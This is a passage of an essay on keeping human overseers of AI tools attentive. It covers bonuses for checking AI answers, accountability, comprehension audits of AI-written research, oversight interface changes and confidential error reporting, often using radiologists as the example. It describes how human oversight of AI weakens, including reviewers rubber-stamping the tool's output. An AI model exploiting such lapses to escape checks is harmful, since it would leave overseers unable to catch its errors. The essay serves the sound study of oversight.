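| Accepted the AI's answer without trying | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17% | 45% | 32% |
| Correct answers | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |

Both bonuses clearly made people accept fewer of the AI's answers, but their effect on accuracy is doubtful. The differences in accuracy are about a tenth of a standard deviation, which chance could normally easily produce in groups of 60 people. Holstein and colleagues report them as highly significant, but that probably has much to do with how they weighted the data. The targeted bonus looks more useful on pictures that people usually classify better than the AI, where accuracy was 57% with it and 50% without a bonus.

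Some participants admitted that they chose to solve a picture only to collect the bonus, even when they agreed with the AI. The second row of the table overstates how often this happened, since an honest solver will often reach the same answer as the AI. But a hospital that paid radiologists to record an independent opinion could expect some of them to record the tool's opinion as their own.

The targeted bonus fits another point in Wharton's summary, that oversight costs less when people can tell where an AI is likely to fail. On pictures without a bonus, the third group was about as accurate as people who had never been offered one, which is a mild reason to doubt that paying for some checks makes people less accurate on the rest. Holstein and colleagues found that the targeted bonus increased mental workload, but they did not measure motivation.

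The participants may not have felt much duty to begin with, though. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of people making decisions with AI, all of which recruited online workers, and warns that money can become these workers' main motive, rather than the importance of the decision. An experiment with such workers can show how people respond to a bonus, but it would probably miss the bonus's effect on a professional norm.

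### Answering for a decision

Employers can also make people explain their decisions. In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported that students in a simulated flight task were less likely to rely uncritically on an automated aid if they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In an earlier experiment with professional pilots, the same research group found that imposing accountability had no significant effect, but pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors.

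Feeling accountable in that sense is close to professional duty. The experiment with pilots does not show that an employer can create this feeling, because conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. The form of accountability matters too. In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people think more carefully when they must justify to a well-informed audience, whose views they don't know, how they reached a decision. If they know what the audience wants to hear, they tend to say it. A radiologist who expects her manager to favour the tool would therefore have a reason to agree with it.

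Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, apply this idea to companies whose AI now writes most of their code. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research and call in the people responsible at short notice. Those people would have to explain its design, how they carried it out and what they found, without an AI answering for them. If they could not, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until they understood it. If a quarter of projects would fail an audit, 17 randomly chosen audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, it would take 45 audits to have even a 90% chance.

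As evidence of the problem, Bodkin and colleagues report that human reviewers of open-source AI projects wrote about half as many comments per line of code in mid-2026 as in early 2024. Meanwhile, the amount of code from a typical regular contributor nearly tripled. Reviewers may therefore be writing as many comments as before about far more code, which would not mean that they care less. But Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher they quote, suspects that motivation is part of the problem, writing that researchers are "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research that models carry out.

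The audits would involve no payment, and Bodkin and colleagues insist that a failure must not affect anyone's performance review. Staff would also see which of their coworkers understand their own work, which could restore some of the reputation that careful people lose when an AI gets the credit. But a team whose release is on hold may still feel blamed, and staff could take the audits as a sign that managers expect them not to understand their own work. No company has yet tried the method. It would also suit a large research project better than routine work such as reading scans, because a careful radiologist may not remember the two-hundredth clear scan of the week well enough to discuss it.

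### Making the work worth doing

Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, tried to improve the oversight work itself. For three months, they followed eight tutors on a university statistics course. Each tutor reviewed at least five conversations a week between students and an AI learning assistant. The tutors found the task repetitive and could not tell whether their comments changed anything. One called it "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", because tutors were there to help students.

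In the ninth week, the researchers changed the interface. Tutors could now choose which conversations to review, share odd cases with one another, write to students and receive replies to their comments. The researchers also revised the assistant's instructions once to reflect what the tutors had written. Afterwards, all but one tutor rated their understanding and mastery of the task higher. They said they valued the sharing, yet all but one rated their connection to other people the same or lower. They remained unsure whether their work mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that no interface can solve this unless overseers' corrections reach the system and the people it affects.

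This method has the most direct evidence on motivation of those discussed here, but the evidence is ratings and comments from eight people, with no comparison group. The study did not measure how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors caught. Letting overseers choose what to review could make them miss more, because a rare error may be in a conversation that looks dull. The tutors' doubts suggest a simple improvement for a hospital, which could tell radiologists what happened to the patients whose bleeds they caught and show them how the supplier used their corrections.

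### Reporting mistakes without punishment

Confidential reporting, as used in aviation, can reveal lapses that planted errors would miss. Since 1976, US pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report safety problems, including their own mistakes, in confidence to NASA. If someone reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty, though not for crimes or accidents. NASA cannot punish pilots, which makes the promise of confidentiality easier to believe.

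A radiologist with similar protection could report that she had been signing unmarked scans after a glance, and explain whether she was tired, rushed or confident in the tool, which a catch rate would not show. She would be less likely to report it if the hospital also punished people for missing planted errors. Immunity is itself a reward, so a report does not prove that she acted from conscience. A rise in reports would not show that people had become more careful either, since they might be making more mistakes or admitting more of them.

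The table compares the methods by the mechanisms through which incentives and measures could weaken a motive.

| Method | What it could avoid | What it risks | Effect on motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for planted errors | Loss of a sense of competence, since each catch is good news | Colleagues attribute careful work to money | Not measured; the workers were simulated |
| Planted errors with feedback only | Doubt about whether people check for money | Loss of autonomy if scores lead to penalties | Not measured in the airport studies |
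| Bonus for independent answers | Some loss of autonomy, since people choose when to earn it | A show of thinking for money | Not measured; workload rose |
| Accountability for decisions | Careful work going unseen | Fear of blame replaces duty | Only pilots' own reports of feeling accountable |
| Comprehension audits | Payment, individual penalties and unseen work | Staff take the audits as distrust | Not yet tried |
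| Changes to the interface | Loss of autonomy and of a sense of competence | Overseers avoid dull cases | Ratings from eight tutors |
| Reporting without punishment | Pressure from threats | Immunity becomes the reason to report | Numbers of reports do not measure it |

A hospital can add a bonus later, but removing one may not undo any harm it caused, just as removing the Haifa fine did not. A cautious hospital would therefore start with planted errors and private feedback, and offer money only if radiologists still missed too many errors. It could then let them give the bonus to charity, as most students given that choice did in the Gothenburg blood experiment.
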